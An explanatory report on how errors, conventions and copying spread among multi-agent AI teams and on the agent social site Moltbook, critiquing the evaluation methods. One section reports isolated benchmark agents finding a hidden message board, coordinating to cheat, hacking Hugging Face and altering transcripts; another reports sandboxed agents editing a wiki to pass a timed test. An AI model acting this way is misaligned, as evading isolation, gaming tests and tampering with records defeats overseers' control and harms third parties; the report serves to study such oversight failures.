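Agents that share a task can spread an error without arguing for it, because they build on one another's work. This happened in the AI Village, where AI Digest gives agents from several companies their own computers, written memories and a shared group chat. In June 2025, four agents were planning a public reading of a story they had written. One of them, based on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Claude took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one. All four agents then searched for the missing contacts for four days, although people in the chat repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

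The agents' memories helped the false claim persist, because correcting a claim in the chat does not by itself remove it from an agent's notes. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an organizer who told the agents that one of them had probably imagined some lost sign-ups, and that all of them had then recorded this in memory.

Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says the agents lost more than eight hours to the false claim, and blames their tendency to agree with one another. She calls such episodes "existence proofs". The Village had one copy of each model and no repeated runs, so the episode shows that a false claim can take over a whole team, but not how often this happens. The same chat also helped agents in a contest to play the most games, where they did better by copying others' successful choices. Not everything spread.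 Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed a picture for the story to all the other agents, and none of them used it.

The reading went ahead with 23 people. An evaluator who scored only the event would have missed the four-day search.

### Four measures of hidden failure

Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) built the 900 team tasks in *AgentCollabBench* to expose failures that a final result can hide. The tasks cover software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). In each task, the researchers plant an instruction or a piece of information and track what happens to it. They tested four fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, GPT 4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

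| Measure | What the researchers plant | How they score it | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction decay | A rule for one agent, whose peers then treat breaking it as normal | Share of the agent's turns that break the rule | Qwen, 0.9% | Llama, 10.1% |
| Tracer durability | A unique string that agents should pass on exactly | Deepest layer of the network it reaches, as a share of the total depth | Qwen, 94.0% | Llama, 62.6% |
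| Consensus pollution | A false fact in one agent's context | Share of later responses that endorse it or rely on it | GPT, 17.7% | Llama, 40.3% |
| Cross-task leakage | Private strings in one task | Share of them that appear in the team's next task | GPT, 2.6% | Llama, 4.9% |

Language models judge the first and third measures, while software searches for exact strings in the other two, so a correct paraphrase of a tracer counts as a loss. The models had different strengths. For example, Qwen was best at keeping instructions and tracers, but 20.7% of its responses relied on the false fact. The differences in leakage between models were not statistically significant.

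### Layout and choice of model

The tasks use five layouts: a chain, a branching tree, a network whose branches converge, a fully connected network and custom networks. Depending on the model, the layout explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far tracers survived. Mazumder and colleagues consider this comparable to the effect of choosing a different model, where average tracer durability differed by 31 percentage points between the best and worst models. For GPT 4.1 mini, durability was 50% on converging networks, 78% on trees and between 96% and 100% on fully connected and custom networks.

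Fully connected teams do well on this measure largely because a tracer can reach everyone in one step. Comparing chains with converging networks is more informative, since both must pass information through several agents. Depending on the model, a link in a converging network lost the tracer 1.6 to 5.0 times as often as a link in a chain.

Many of these losses happened when an agent combined several inputs. In one example, one agent specifies a verified software package, another specifies a different one, and a third writes a complete, valid final configuration that leaves out the verified package. These losses compound over several steps. If each link loses a tracer 5% of the time, the tracer has an 81% chance of surviving four links. At a 25% loss rate, the chance is 32%.

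Some of the 7% to 40% may come from the tasks rather than the layout, because Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular layout. A code review might use a chain, while a group decision might use a fully connected network. The researchers compared sets of tasks with the same subject area and complexity, but they did not run the same task on different layouts.

Layout affected the other measures less consistently. The spread of the false fact differed significantly between layouts only for Llama, though the difference for GPT 4.1 mini was close to significant. Testing a single layout might therefore give a reasonable estimate of false-belief spread for some models, but a very poor estimate of whether important details survive.

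### Modelling an error in a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how one false claim spreads through a team. They draw a link from agent j to agent i if j's output becomes part of i's prompt, which an evaluator can read from the message logs. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i repeats or relies on the claim in round t. In the next round, it is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + [1 − sᵢ(t)] × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

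where the product covers all the agents whose output i reads. β is the probability that one of these agents passes the error on in a round, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it. If β is 0.4 and an agent reads two others that both rely on the error, it adopts the error with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

This is a simple contagion, because one source can be enough. The formula doesn't account for sources that contradict the error, so it leaves out the conflicts between inputs that made agents drop information in *AgentCollabBench*.

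When few agents rely on the error, it tends to grow if

βρ > δ,

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. This number measures how strongly the links allow an error to build on itself. In a fully connected team of six, ρ is 5. In a star, where five workers exchange messages only with a supervisor, it is √5, or about 2.2. If β is 0.15 and δ is 0.5, an error grows in the fully connected team (0.75 > 0.5) but dies out in the star (0.34 < 0.5).

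The condition can mislead for pipelines. If messages only move forward, ρ is zero, so the condition never predicts growth. But at β = 0.92, an error in the first of six agents would still reach the last 66% of the time in a single pass. Xie and colleagues treat the condition as a rough guide and do not claim that its predictions are calibrated.

The model closely matched the average spread in their experiments, but they fitted β and δ separately for each layout. β was 0.92 in a layered network, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a decentralized network. Since β is meant to describe how susceptible the agents are, it should not depend so strongly on the layout. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that a value measured in one team would predict spread in another. El and colleagues had stronger evidence for their rule about changing answers because they tested it on networks they had not used for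 fitting.

### Where an error starts

In teams built with six popular software frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, it jumped to the workers once the central supervisor adopted it. In teams where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly every agent within three steps.

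In tests of two star-shaped teams, the infection rate depended on where the error started. When it started with the supervisor, the rate was 100% in both. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the error could reach other workers only through the supervisor. In a LangGraph team with one supervisor and five workers, an evaluator who chose the starting agent at random would get an average of about 25%, which would greatly understate the danger of an error by the supervisor.

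Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as agents build on them. Teams corrected at step 2, 4 or 6 had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work containing the error. But these figures count only work done before the correction, so they would rise with delay even if every correction worked. To measure resistance to correction, an evaluator would need to count the agents that still rely on the error afterwards. The AI Village agents kept searching after people had corrected them, which is a more direct example, but only a single case.

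### Blocking the spread

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues placed software between the agents that splits each message into separate claims. It compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones, passes on those that agree and returns those that conflict to the sender for rewriting. For uncertain claims, the researchers tried three settings. They compared these with asking agents to review their own messages and with two existing safeguards:

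| Protection | Error kept out of final output | Usable output without the error | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Label uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Check uncertain claims from hubs | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Check all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, a message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| A guard on message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

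The two existing safeguards often kept the error out but left the team without a usable result, so an evaluator needs to know both how often the error is kept out and how often the team produces a usable result. Checking only the hubs protected the team almost as well as checking every agent, and used just over half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

Some results in LangGraph were weaker than these averages. With the cheapest setting, the software kept out only 58% of errors that the researchers had worded to sound official. Screening claims without blocking any barely helped, as the error stayed out of the final output in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% without any protection. The software checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it may do worse where no reliable reference exists.

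### Cascades of work

Useful work can also spread unevenly through a team. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded more than 1.5 million steps in which agents, in teams of 8 to 512, delegated work or revised, contradicted and merged one another's claims. A cascade here means all the steps that trace back to one original claim, so a large cascade may be productive.

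About 30% of the 411,300 cascades had at least eight steps, and the largest had 1,320. Above eight steps, the sizes roughly followed a heavy-tailed power law with an exponent of 2.22, up to a cutoff. In that range, cascades with at least ten times a given number of steps were about 17 times as rare as cascades with at least that number.

Venkatesh and Cui report the heaviest tails in mesh networks and planning tasks. For delegation during planning, the exponent was 2.24 in chains and 1.94 in meshes; a lower exponent means very large cascades are more common. But the reported difference between chains and meshes is exactly 0.30 in all 16 combinations of task and type of step. This difference would normally vary across separate estimates, so the size of the effect of network layout needs checking against the raw data. The largest cascades also grew with team size, but the researchers gave larger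 teams more work, which could explain part of the increase.

Large teams were better at starting new lines of work than at bringing them together. A measure of how much work agents merged fell from 0.21 for short cascades in small teams to 0.07 for the largest cascades in teams of 512. Among runs with the most intense coordination, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Difficult tasks could cause both the failures and the contradictions, so Venkatesh and Cui tested an intervention that made agents merge their work whenever new branches outpaced merging. It consistently raised task success, most where the imbalance had been greatest. This is better evidence that too little merging causes failures than the comparison between failed and successful runs.

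### What a final score leaves out

A correct final answer alone doesn't show whether a team combined its members' work or one agent happened to be right. Poor results can be just as uninformative. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a computer game. All the games were bad, so scoring them would have revealed little about how the teams differed.

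Coordination varied widely between models. Teams of 80 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. An evaluator who looked only at the merge rate could have mistaken this for good teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

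A worse score on a process measure may not mean a worse task result, because a team may not need everything it loses. Mazumder and colleagues did not test whether worse scores on their four measures lead to worse task results. Evaluators should report both process scores and task results, and check whether the scores predict the results for the tasks they care about.

### Joint projects among agents meant to be isolated

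In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, in separate environments that were supposed to prevent communication. About 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used it to look for ways to cheat on the benchmark, and about 700 took part in hacking the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the joint projects developed. Wijk and Cotra work at the AI evaluation organization METR, and Greenblatt at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

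The main board began on 8 July, when one agent asked for help with a task it believed was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began to divide up the work. While active, the new agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. Nine of 30 randomly selected agents had received work that traced back to the new agent. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 49%.

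The coordinator was a hub in the flow of work, although every agent on the board could read the same messages. To find this hub, an evaluator would have needed to map who gave work to whom, because a map of who could contact whom would not have shown it.

Conventions spread too. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, after the board had become crowded, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Later, an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox seven minutes after it was created and copied the idea. The investigators used the agents' written reasoning to distinguish copying from reinvention, since the board alone showed only that several agents had mailboxes.

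The largest joint project grew much faster. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one agent posted a result that others could use. Many agents might have joined without following the others, even though the rise looks like herding, because about 95% of the participants ran on the same model and could read the same result. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. To measure herding, an evaluator would have to show the posted result to isolated agents and tell only some of them that others had joined.

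Activity fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many agents, including important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the project would have faded on its own.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. Agents also communicated through other channels, but these probably carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

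The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. Messages from an earlier board were gone because OpenAI had switched to a new copy of the underlying system on 6 July. The selected transcripts covered only agents that had interacted with the board, so the investigators could not use them to learn why most of the tens of thousands of agents never did.

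Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data and checked what they could. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The message counts are therefore probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents joined.

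### When the designer has the logs

Most teams are much easier to observe because the designer decides which agents read one another's output, and the software can save every prompt. Xie and colleagues could therefore derive their network from message logs, and Venkatesh and Cui could trace each claim to the earlier claims it was based on. An evaluator of such a team can reasonably assume access to nearly everything, even though each agent sees only part of it.

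Anthropic tested groups of four agents that discussed two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups based on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The evaluator knew every fact and could see when a group had failed to combine them, but the agents in the discussion could not.

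Complete logs help only if someone examines them in time, and the designer's plan of the network is useful only if agents have no other way to communicate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the hacking while it was happening. The planned network had no links between agents, so Xie and colleagues' model would have predicted no spread. Made-up words, which can trace a message back to its seed, could also reveal hidden links if they appear in the logs of agents that should have no way to receive them.

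## Moltbook: tracing spread on a platform from outside

Researchers who study Moltbook can see only what the site makes public, which doesn't include the agents' prompts. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities, comment on posts or on other comments, and vote. The votes an agent receives count toward its karma, a public reputation score. People can read the site but are supposed to take part only through their agents. Meta has since acquired it (Trajano and Cayabyab, *Why Agentic AI Social Networks are a Southeast Asian Concern*, 2026).

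The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that works with many language models and keeps an agent running on its owner's hardware. Every few hours, OpenClaw wakes the agent to browse the site and decide whether to post.

The public data include the text, author and time of posts and comments, along with vote totals, karma and follower counts. They don't show what an agent read on a visit, which model it runs on or what its owner told it to do.

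Even the record of what agents wrote has gaps. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents between Moltbook's launch and 6 October 2026. From June onwards, their software caught only about 85% of new posts. When they studied the shape of discussions, they left out posts with at least 100 comments because the stored discussions under them may be incomplete. These posts make up 0.49% of the total but hold about 62% of all comments. They also removed posts that spam bots had flooded, which were 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

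### Cascades built from shared phrases

In *Molt Dynamics* (also released as *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*), Yee and Sharma (2026) used a public archive of Moltbook to reconstruct cascades from 28 January to 20 February. They treated a distinctive phrase of two to five words as a cascade if at least five agents had used it, and counted each of those agents as an adopter. They also found 317 cascades of shared code modules and six cascades of habits such as a formatting style.

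The latest version of the paper keeps the main figures from the first, which appeared in March: 90,704 active agents, 10,323 cascades and a power-law exponent of 2.57. The abstract calls the cascades "propagation events", but each one covers all the agents that used a phrase. The median cascade has 158 adopters and the largest has 48,858, or 54% of all active agents. Among cascades with at least 104 adopters, an exponent of 2.57 means that the number of cascades of at least a given size falls by a factor of about 37 for each tenfold increase in that size.

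Some of the counts need checking against the raw data. There are exactly 10,000 phrase cascades, which suggests the software stopped at a limit. If so, the total doesn't measure how many phrases spread. Yee and Sharma also report 8,585,511 adoptions, or about 832 per cascade, but the mean cascade size is 322.5. The higher figure may include repeated use by the same agent.

### Would the phrase have appeared anyway?

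A shared two-word phrase is weak evidence that one agent learned it from another. If one agent in 10,000 would write a certain phrase during the three weeks without having seen it on the site, about nine of the 90,704 agents would use it, and the chance that at least five would is about 95%. A phrase used by only one in every 574 agents would match the median cascade in size.

Agents may also share a phrase because they got it from the same outside source. Moltbook gives them an instruction file with ideas for posts, such as "share something you helped your human with today". Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found "my human" in 17.2% of posts from the site's first days. Some agents may have picked it up from others, but any agent with the file could have used it without reading other posts. A count of shared phrases would make this look like a large cascade.

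Copied text adds to the problem. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues classify about 51% of comments from nine days of activity as copies of templates. A template contains many phrases of two to five words, so a single copied comment can enlarge many cascades at once, and those cascades are then not independent evidence.

The power law doesn't rule out coincidence either. In ordinary language, a few words are extremely common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law, so counting how many agents use each phrase can produce a heavy tail even if no agent reads another's posts. The shared code modules are better evidence because Yee and Sharma matched them by exact contents. Two agents are unlikely to write the same long module independently, although both could have downloaded it from elsewhere.

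An evaluator who counts a phrase's cascades needs to compare the real data with a shuffled version that keeps how much each agent writes and how common the phrase is each day, but changes which agents use it. Suppose 40% of the phrase's users had replied to an earlier user before they first wrote it, and the figure is 38% after shuffling. Only the difference of two percentage points could be evidence of transmission. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for the site's interaction network, which differs from randomized versions on several measures.

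Shuffling doesn't remove every coincidence, since agents that reply to one another may share a model or an interest. Running the same agents without a feed would give a stronger baseline, but outside researchers can't do this for Moltbook because they don't know which models and instructions the agents had.

### Repeated exposure

Yee and Sharma also estimated how adoption changes with the number of times an agent has been exposed to a phrase. Their logistic model gives the probability of adoption after E exposures as

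P(E) = 1 / [1 + e^(4.88 − 0.328E + 0.0074E²)].

They also fitted a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which agents that have not yet adopted do so. In this model, each further exposure multiplies the rate by 0.528. The two models imply these values:

| Exposures | Probability of adoption, logistic model | Adoption rate compared with no exposure, Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 53% |
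| 5 | 3.2% | 4% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.2% |

Yee and Sharma read both results as saturation, where each further exposure helps less than the one before. Neither model shows this over the first dozen or so exposures. In the logistic model, the negative E² term shrinks each successive gain in log-odds, but the probability itself rises faster and faster until about the twelfth exposure and peaks at around 22. This result therefore doesn't rule out complex contagion. In the Cox model, even the first exposure lowers the adoption rate.

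Differences between agents could produce both patterns. A busy agent sees a phrase more often and also writes more text, so it is more likely to use the phrase by chance, which would make exposure appear to increase adoption. Agents inclined to use the phrase may do so early, so those that have not used it after many exposures are the least likely to adopt it, which would make exposure appear to reduce adoption. The logistic model also explains little of the variation in adoption, with a pseudo-R² of 0.028.

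Researchers can only estimate exposure because the archive does not record what agents read. The reply network is a poor substitute because agents on Moltbook find most content by browsing communities and a ranked feed. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents came through a new post with fewer than ten upvotes. The reply network includes the agents that answered such a post, but not those that only read it.

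### Hubs, neighbours and daily drift

Ng and colleagues tested their four assumptions about agent populations on data from 39,700 Moltbook agents. They built a network of replies from 31 January to 8 February, divided the agents by number of links into hubs, a middle group and a periphery, and tracked each agent's karma. Hubs and peripheral agents had clearly different karma over time, and karma varied much more among hubs. Ng and colleagues interpret this greater variance as evidence that the network amplifies differences in engagement.

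Greater activity could produce the same result. If the karma from each post varies independently with a standard deviation of 5, whoever writes it, then total karma has a standard deviation of 10 among agents with four posts and 50 among agents with 100 posts. So if hubs post more, their totals will vary more even without any network influence.

Activity probably doesn't explain everything, though. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.050 between karma and an agent's total number of actions. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points from four posts. When karma is this concentrated, a few accounts can largely determine the correlation. That may also be why *Form Without Function* finds almost no correlation between karma and followers (0.001), while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports 0.43.

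Ng and colleagues' definition of hubs has a more basic problem. A popular post brings its author both replies and votes, so sorting agents by their links in a reply network partly sorts them by popularity, which karma also measures. An evaluator could define hubs from one week's replies, then compare the next week's karma among hubs and other agents that wrote equally often. If the hubs' karma still varied more, the network would be a more plausible cause, but the feed could still be showing their posts to more readers.

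The researchers tested for influence between neighbours by checking whether the karma of an agent's contacts predicted later changes in the agent's karma. It did, and the strength of the relationship changed over time. They also found a relationship in the other direction, and conclude that agents and the network shape each other. But an agent's karma depends on what others think of its posts, so it can change when the agent's behaviour does not. For example, two agents that comment under the same popular post may both gain votes for days without either responding to the other.

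*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined what agents wrote and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes "interaction without influence", in which agents take part extensively but do not adapt to feedback or to the agents they interact with. Both results can be correct, because the votes agents receive may be related even if the content of their posts is not.

Ng and colleagues also found that the distribution of karma changed from each day to the next, and they attribute this to the population's own dynamics, not an outside shock. That is hard to accept for a period in which a security breach took the site offline (31 January), owners then had to reconnect their agents, and a few accounts flooded the site with comments (5 February). The statistical test is also sensitive enough, with 39,700 agents on each day, to detect a gap of about one percentage point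 between the two days' cumulative distributions. Karma would probably produce a gap that large just by accumulating from one day to the next.

Similar questions arise on Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, where researchers have studied similarity and influence among about 32,000 agents with 7 million posts. With this much data, researchers can measure precisely how much linked agents resemble each other, but they cannot determine why from the data alone, for the reasons Shalizi and Thomas gave for human networks. Similarity that grows after agents link up is better evidence of influence than similarity that was there from the start, but a change in a shared model or a new topic on the site could also make the agents more alike.

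### Regularities shared with human communities

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia compared Moltbook with human platforms. Most posts on Moltbook get little attention while a few get a great deal, as on Reddit. The rate at which a post gains comments is roughly inversely proportional to its age, as researchers had found on Twitter. Wider discussions tend to be shallower relative to their size, as they do among humans.

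Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in voting. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook, where average upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power of 0.79. Downvotes can't account for this, since they make up only 0.31% of votes. The exponent stayed below one for authors with high and low karma and for posts of every age. The researchers don't know the cause.

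Larger discussions on Moltbook are also wider but hardly any deeper. Among those with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain of replies typically has three steps and rarely more than seven. Reply trees can miss part of a cascade, because an agent can read a post in one place and repeat the idea in a new post elsewhere, which leaves no link between the two. An evaluator who treated the reply tree as the path of a cascade would miss this and conclude from the shallow trees that almost everything spreads by broadcast.

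De Marzo and colleagues attribute the shared regularities to agents that follow majorities and connect to popular content. The song experiment makes this plausible, but the distributions on Moltbook could have other causes. Attention could also concentrate on a few posts because posts differ in appeal, or because the feed promotes whatever already has votes. Without parallel worlds like those in the song experiment, researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

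The researchers also warn that misinformation could persist indefinitely and reach the whole population through hubs, because in networks with sufficiently heavy tails an epidemic can occur at any level of infectiousness, however low. This result comes from a model of simple contagion on very large networks. To apply it, an evaluator would need to know who reads whom and whether one exposure is enough to infect an agent, and the distributions of comments and subscribers don't show either.

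Some early patterns did not last. At launch, the number of comments per post followed a clean power law, but a lognormal distribution fits the eight-month data better. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and then fell by more than a factor of ten. Yee and Sharma, Ng and colleagues, and Li all used data from the first few weeks, so their results may not describe how the site works now.

### Detecting human prompting from posting times

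In its first days, Moltbook became famous for agents that discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Li argues that people were responsible for most of this. Li bases the argument on OpenClaw's wake-up cycle, which has a minimum interval of four hours on Moltbook. An agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can tell it to post at any time.

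Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 15 and 0.7 hours, which have the same mean, give about 1.8. Li treats values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. The method needs at least three posts, which only 7,807 of the 22,020 authors had. Of these, 26.5% were regular, 36.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between.

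Li then looked for the first author to use keywords from each of six viral topics. Three of these authors were irregular, one was in between, and two had posted too little to classify. None was classified as regular, and Li concludes that the viral episodes were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

Four classifiable authors are too few to support such a strong claim. Four authors drawn at random from those Li could classify would include no regular ones 29% of the time, and at least three irregular ones 14% of the time. The first author to use a keyword may also have had no connection to the later posts. The keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

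Irregular timing can have causes other than a human prompt. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts on a random half of its visits has a coefficient of variation of about 0.7, which puts it in the middle group. If an agent has only three posts, gaps of 4 and 24 hours are enough to class it as irregular, even if it just had nothing to post on the five visits during the longer gap. Conversely, an owner could schedule prompts at regular intervals.

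Li's main check on the method uses the shutdown after the security breach. Agents could return only after their owners reconnected them, and 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But the paper says the outage lasted 44 hours, while Li's timestamps put it at about 68. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 has a coefficient of variation of nearly 2. Unless the calculation leaves out the outage, almost any regular agent that posted both before and soon after it would look human-prompted. Yee and Sharma describe the site as back to normal on the day of the breach, so outside researchers disagree about when it was running.

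Other signals point in the same direction. Irregular agents more often belonged to owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers (28.5% in the most irregular group, 18.3% in the most regular), and their posts looked more promotional or scripted. These differences are small. Timing accounts for about 3% of the variation in the content score. Li acknowledges that there is no sample of posts with known origins to test the classification against. The method gives some evidence about groups of agents, but its labels for individual agents are unreliable.

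### What prompting does to a cascade count

The attribution problem matters even if Li's labels are often wrong, because one owner can run many agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Yee and Sharma require only five agents for a phrase cascade, so one person could create a cascade by giving five agents the same instruction. Li's largest group of accounts with matching names had 167 members, more than the median cascade had. An exposed database also let people post as any agent for a time, so the listed author of an early post may not have written it.

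De Marzo, Marin and Garcia reply that there is far too much activity for people to be directing each interaction. This is a good argument about the typical comment, but a weaker one about the origin of a few famous posts or about phrases that owners put into the standing instructions of many agents.

A cascade that a person starts can still spread among agents, so an evaluator has to study its origin and its spread separately. Li estimates that human influence halves with every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies. The estimate is based on text length, which fell from 108 words in human-prompted posts to 19 words two levels down. Length fell nearly identically in threads that autonomous agents started, from 113 words to 22. This suggests that replies are shorter than posts whoever starts the thread, and the decline doesn't show how long human influence lasts.

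Automated accounts can distort measures of exposure more than measures of cascade size. Li found four accounts that wrote 32.4% of all comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a single operator. These accounts add at most four to a count of distinct adopters, but their 131,399 comments could greatly increase the number of times other agents appear to have encountered a phrase.

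Removing suspicious accounts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li could not classify 64.5% of authors, so a filter based on timing would have to keep or drop most of the population without evidence. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 66.1% of agents as coordinated bots, and removing them made its measure of group interaction worse. The data don't show whether the bots had damaged a cohesive community or had produced most of the group interaction themselves.

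### Exposure logs and model identity

The public data are good enough to measure how much agents post, how attention is divided and how quickly it fades. They also give a rough upper limit on the spread of an exact phrase. If 158 agents used it, anywhere from zero to 157 of them could have picked it up from another agent on the site, not counting any whose posts are missing from the data.

An exposure log would narrow this range. Agents read Moltbook through requests to its server, so the operator could record which posts it sent to which agent, and when. An evaluator could compare agents that visited just before a post dropped out of the feed with those that visited just after. Suppose there are 1,000 agents in each group, and 30 of the first and 20 of the second later use an unusual phrase from the post. Exposure would account for about ten of the first group's 30 uses. The 95% interval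 for the difference would run from about −0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, so the evaluator would need to combine many posts before drawing a conclusion.

Agents that visit at different times may also differ in other ways, so it matters which model each agent runs on. An evaluator who knew this could compare exposed and unexposed agents on the same model and measure how often that model uses the phrase without a feed. Yee and Sharma suggest getting this information from the platform, but OpenClaw runs on owners' hardware, so the platform may not have it and owners might have to report it. An anonymous code for each owner would show when several adopters belonged to the same person. A marker for posts that followed a direct instruction would replace the guesswork about timing.

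A public wiki shows that records of what agents were exposed to can exist outside a laboratory. In June 2026, thousands of agents found they could edit the wiki from inside their sandboxes and used it to help one another pass a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, had a complete public record of what each agent wrote and what it could see before writing. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so it could not have carried over habits from earlier visits.

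Three simple models of copying, each with one adjustable number, reproduced how many agents gathered on a page, which pieces they used to build their names, and the pattern of pages being consistent internally but different from one another. Matching these patterns is only indirect evidence of copying, as it is on Moltbook. Researchers can also test for copying directly by using the wiki's record to check whether agents that saw different pages made different choices.
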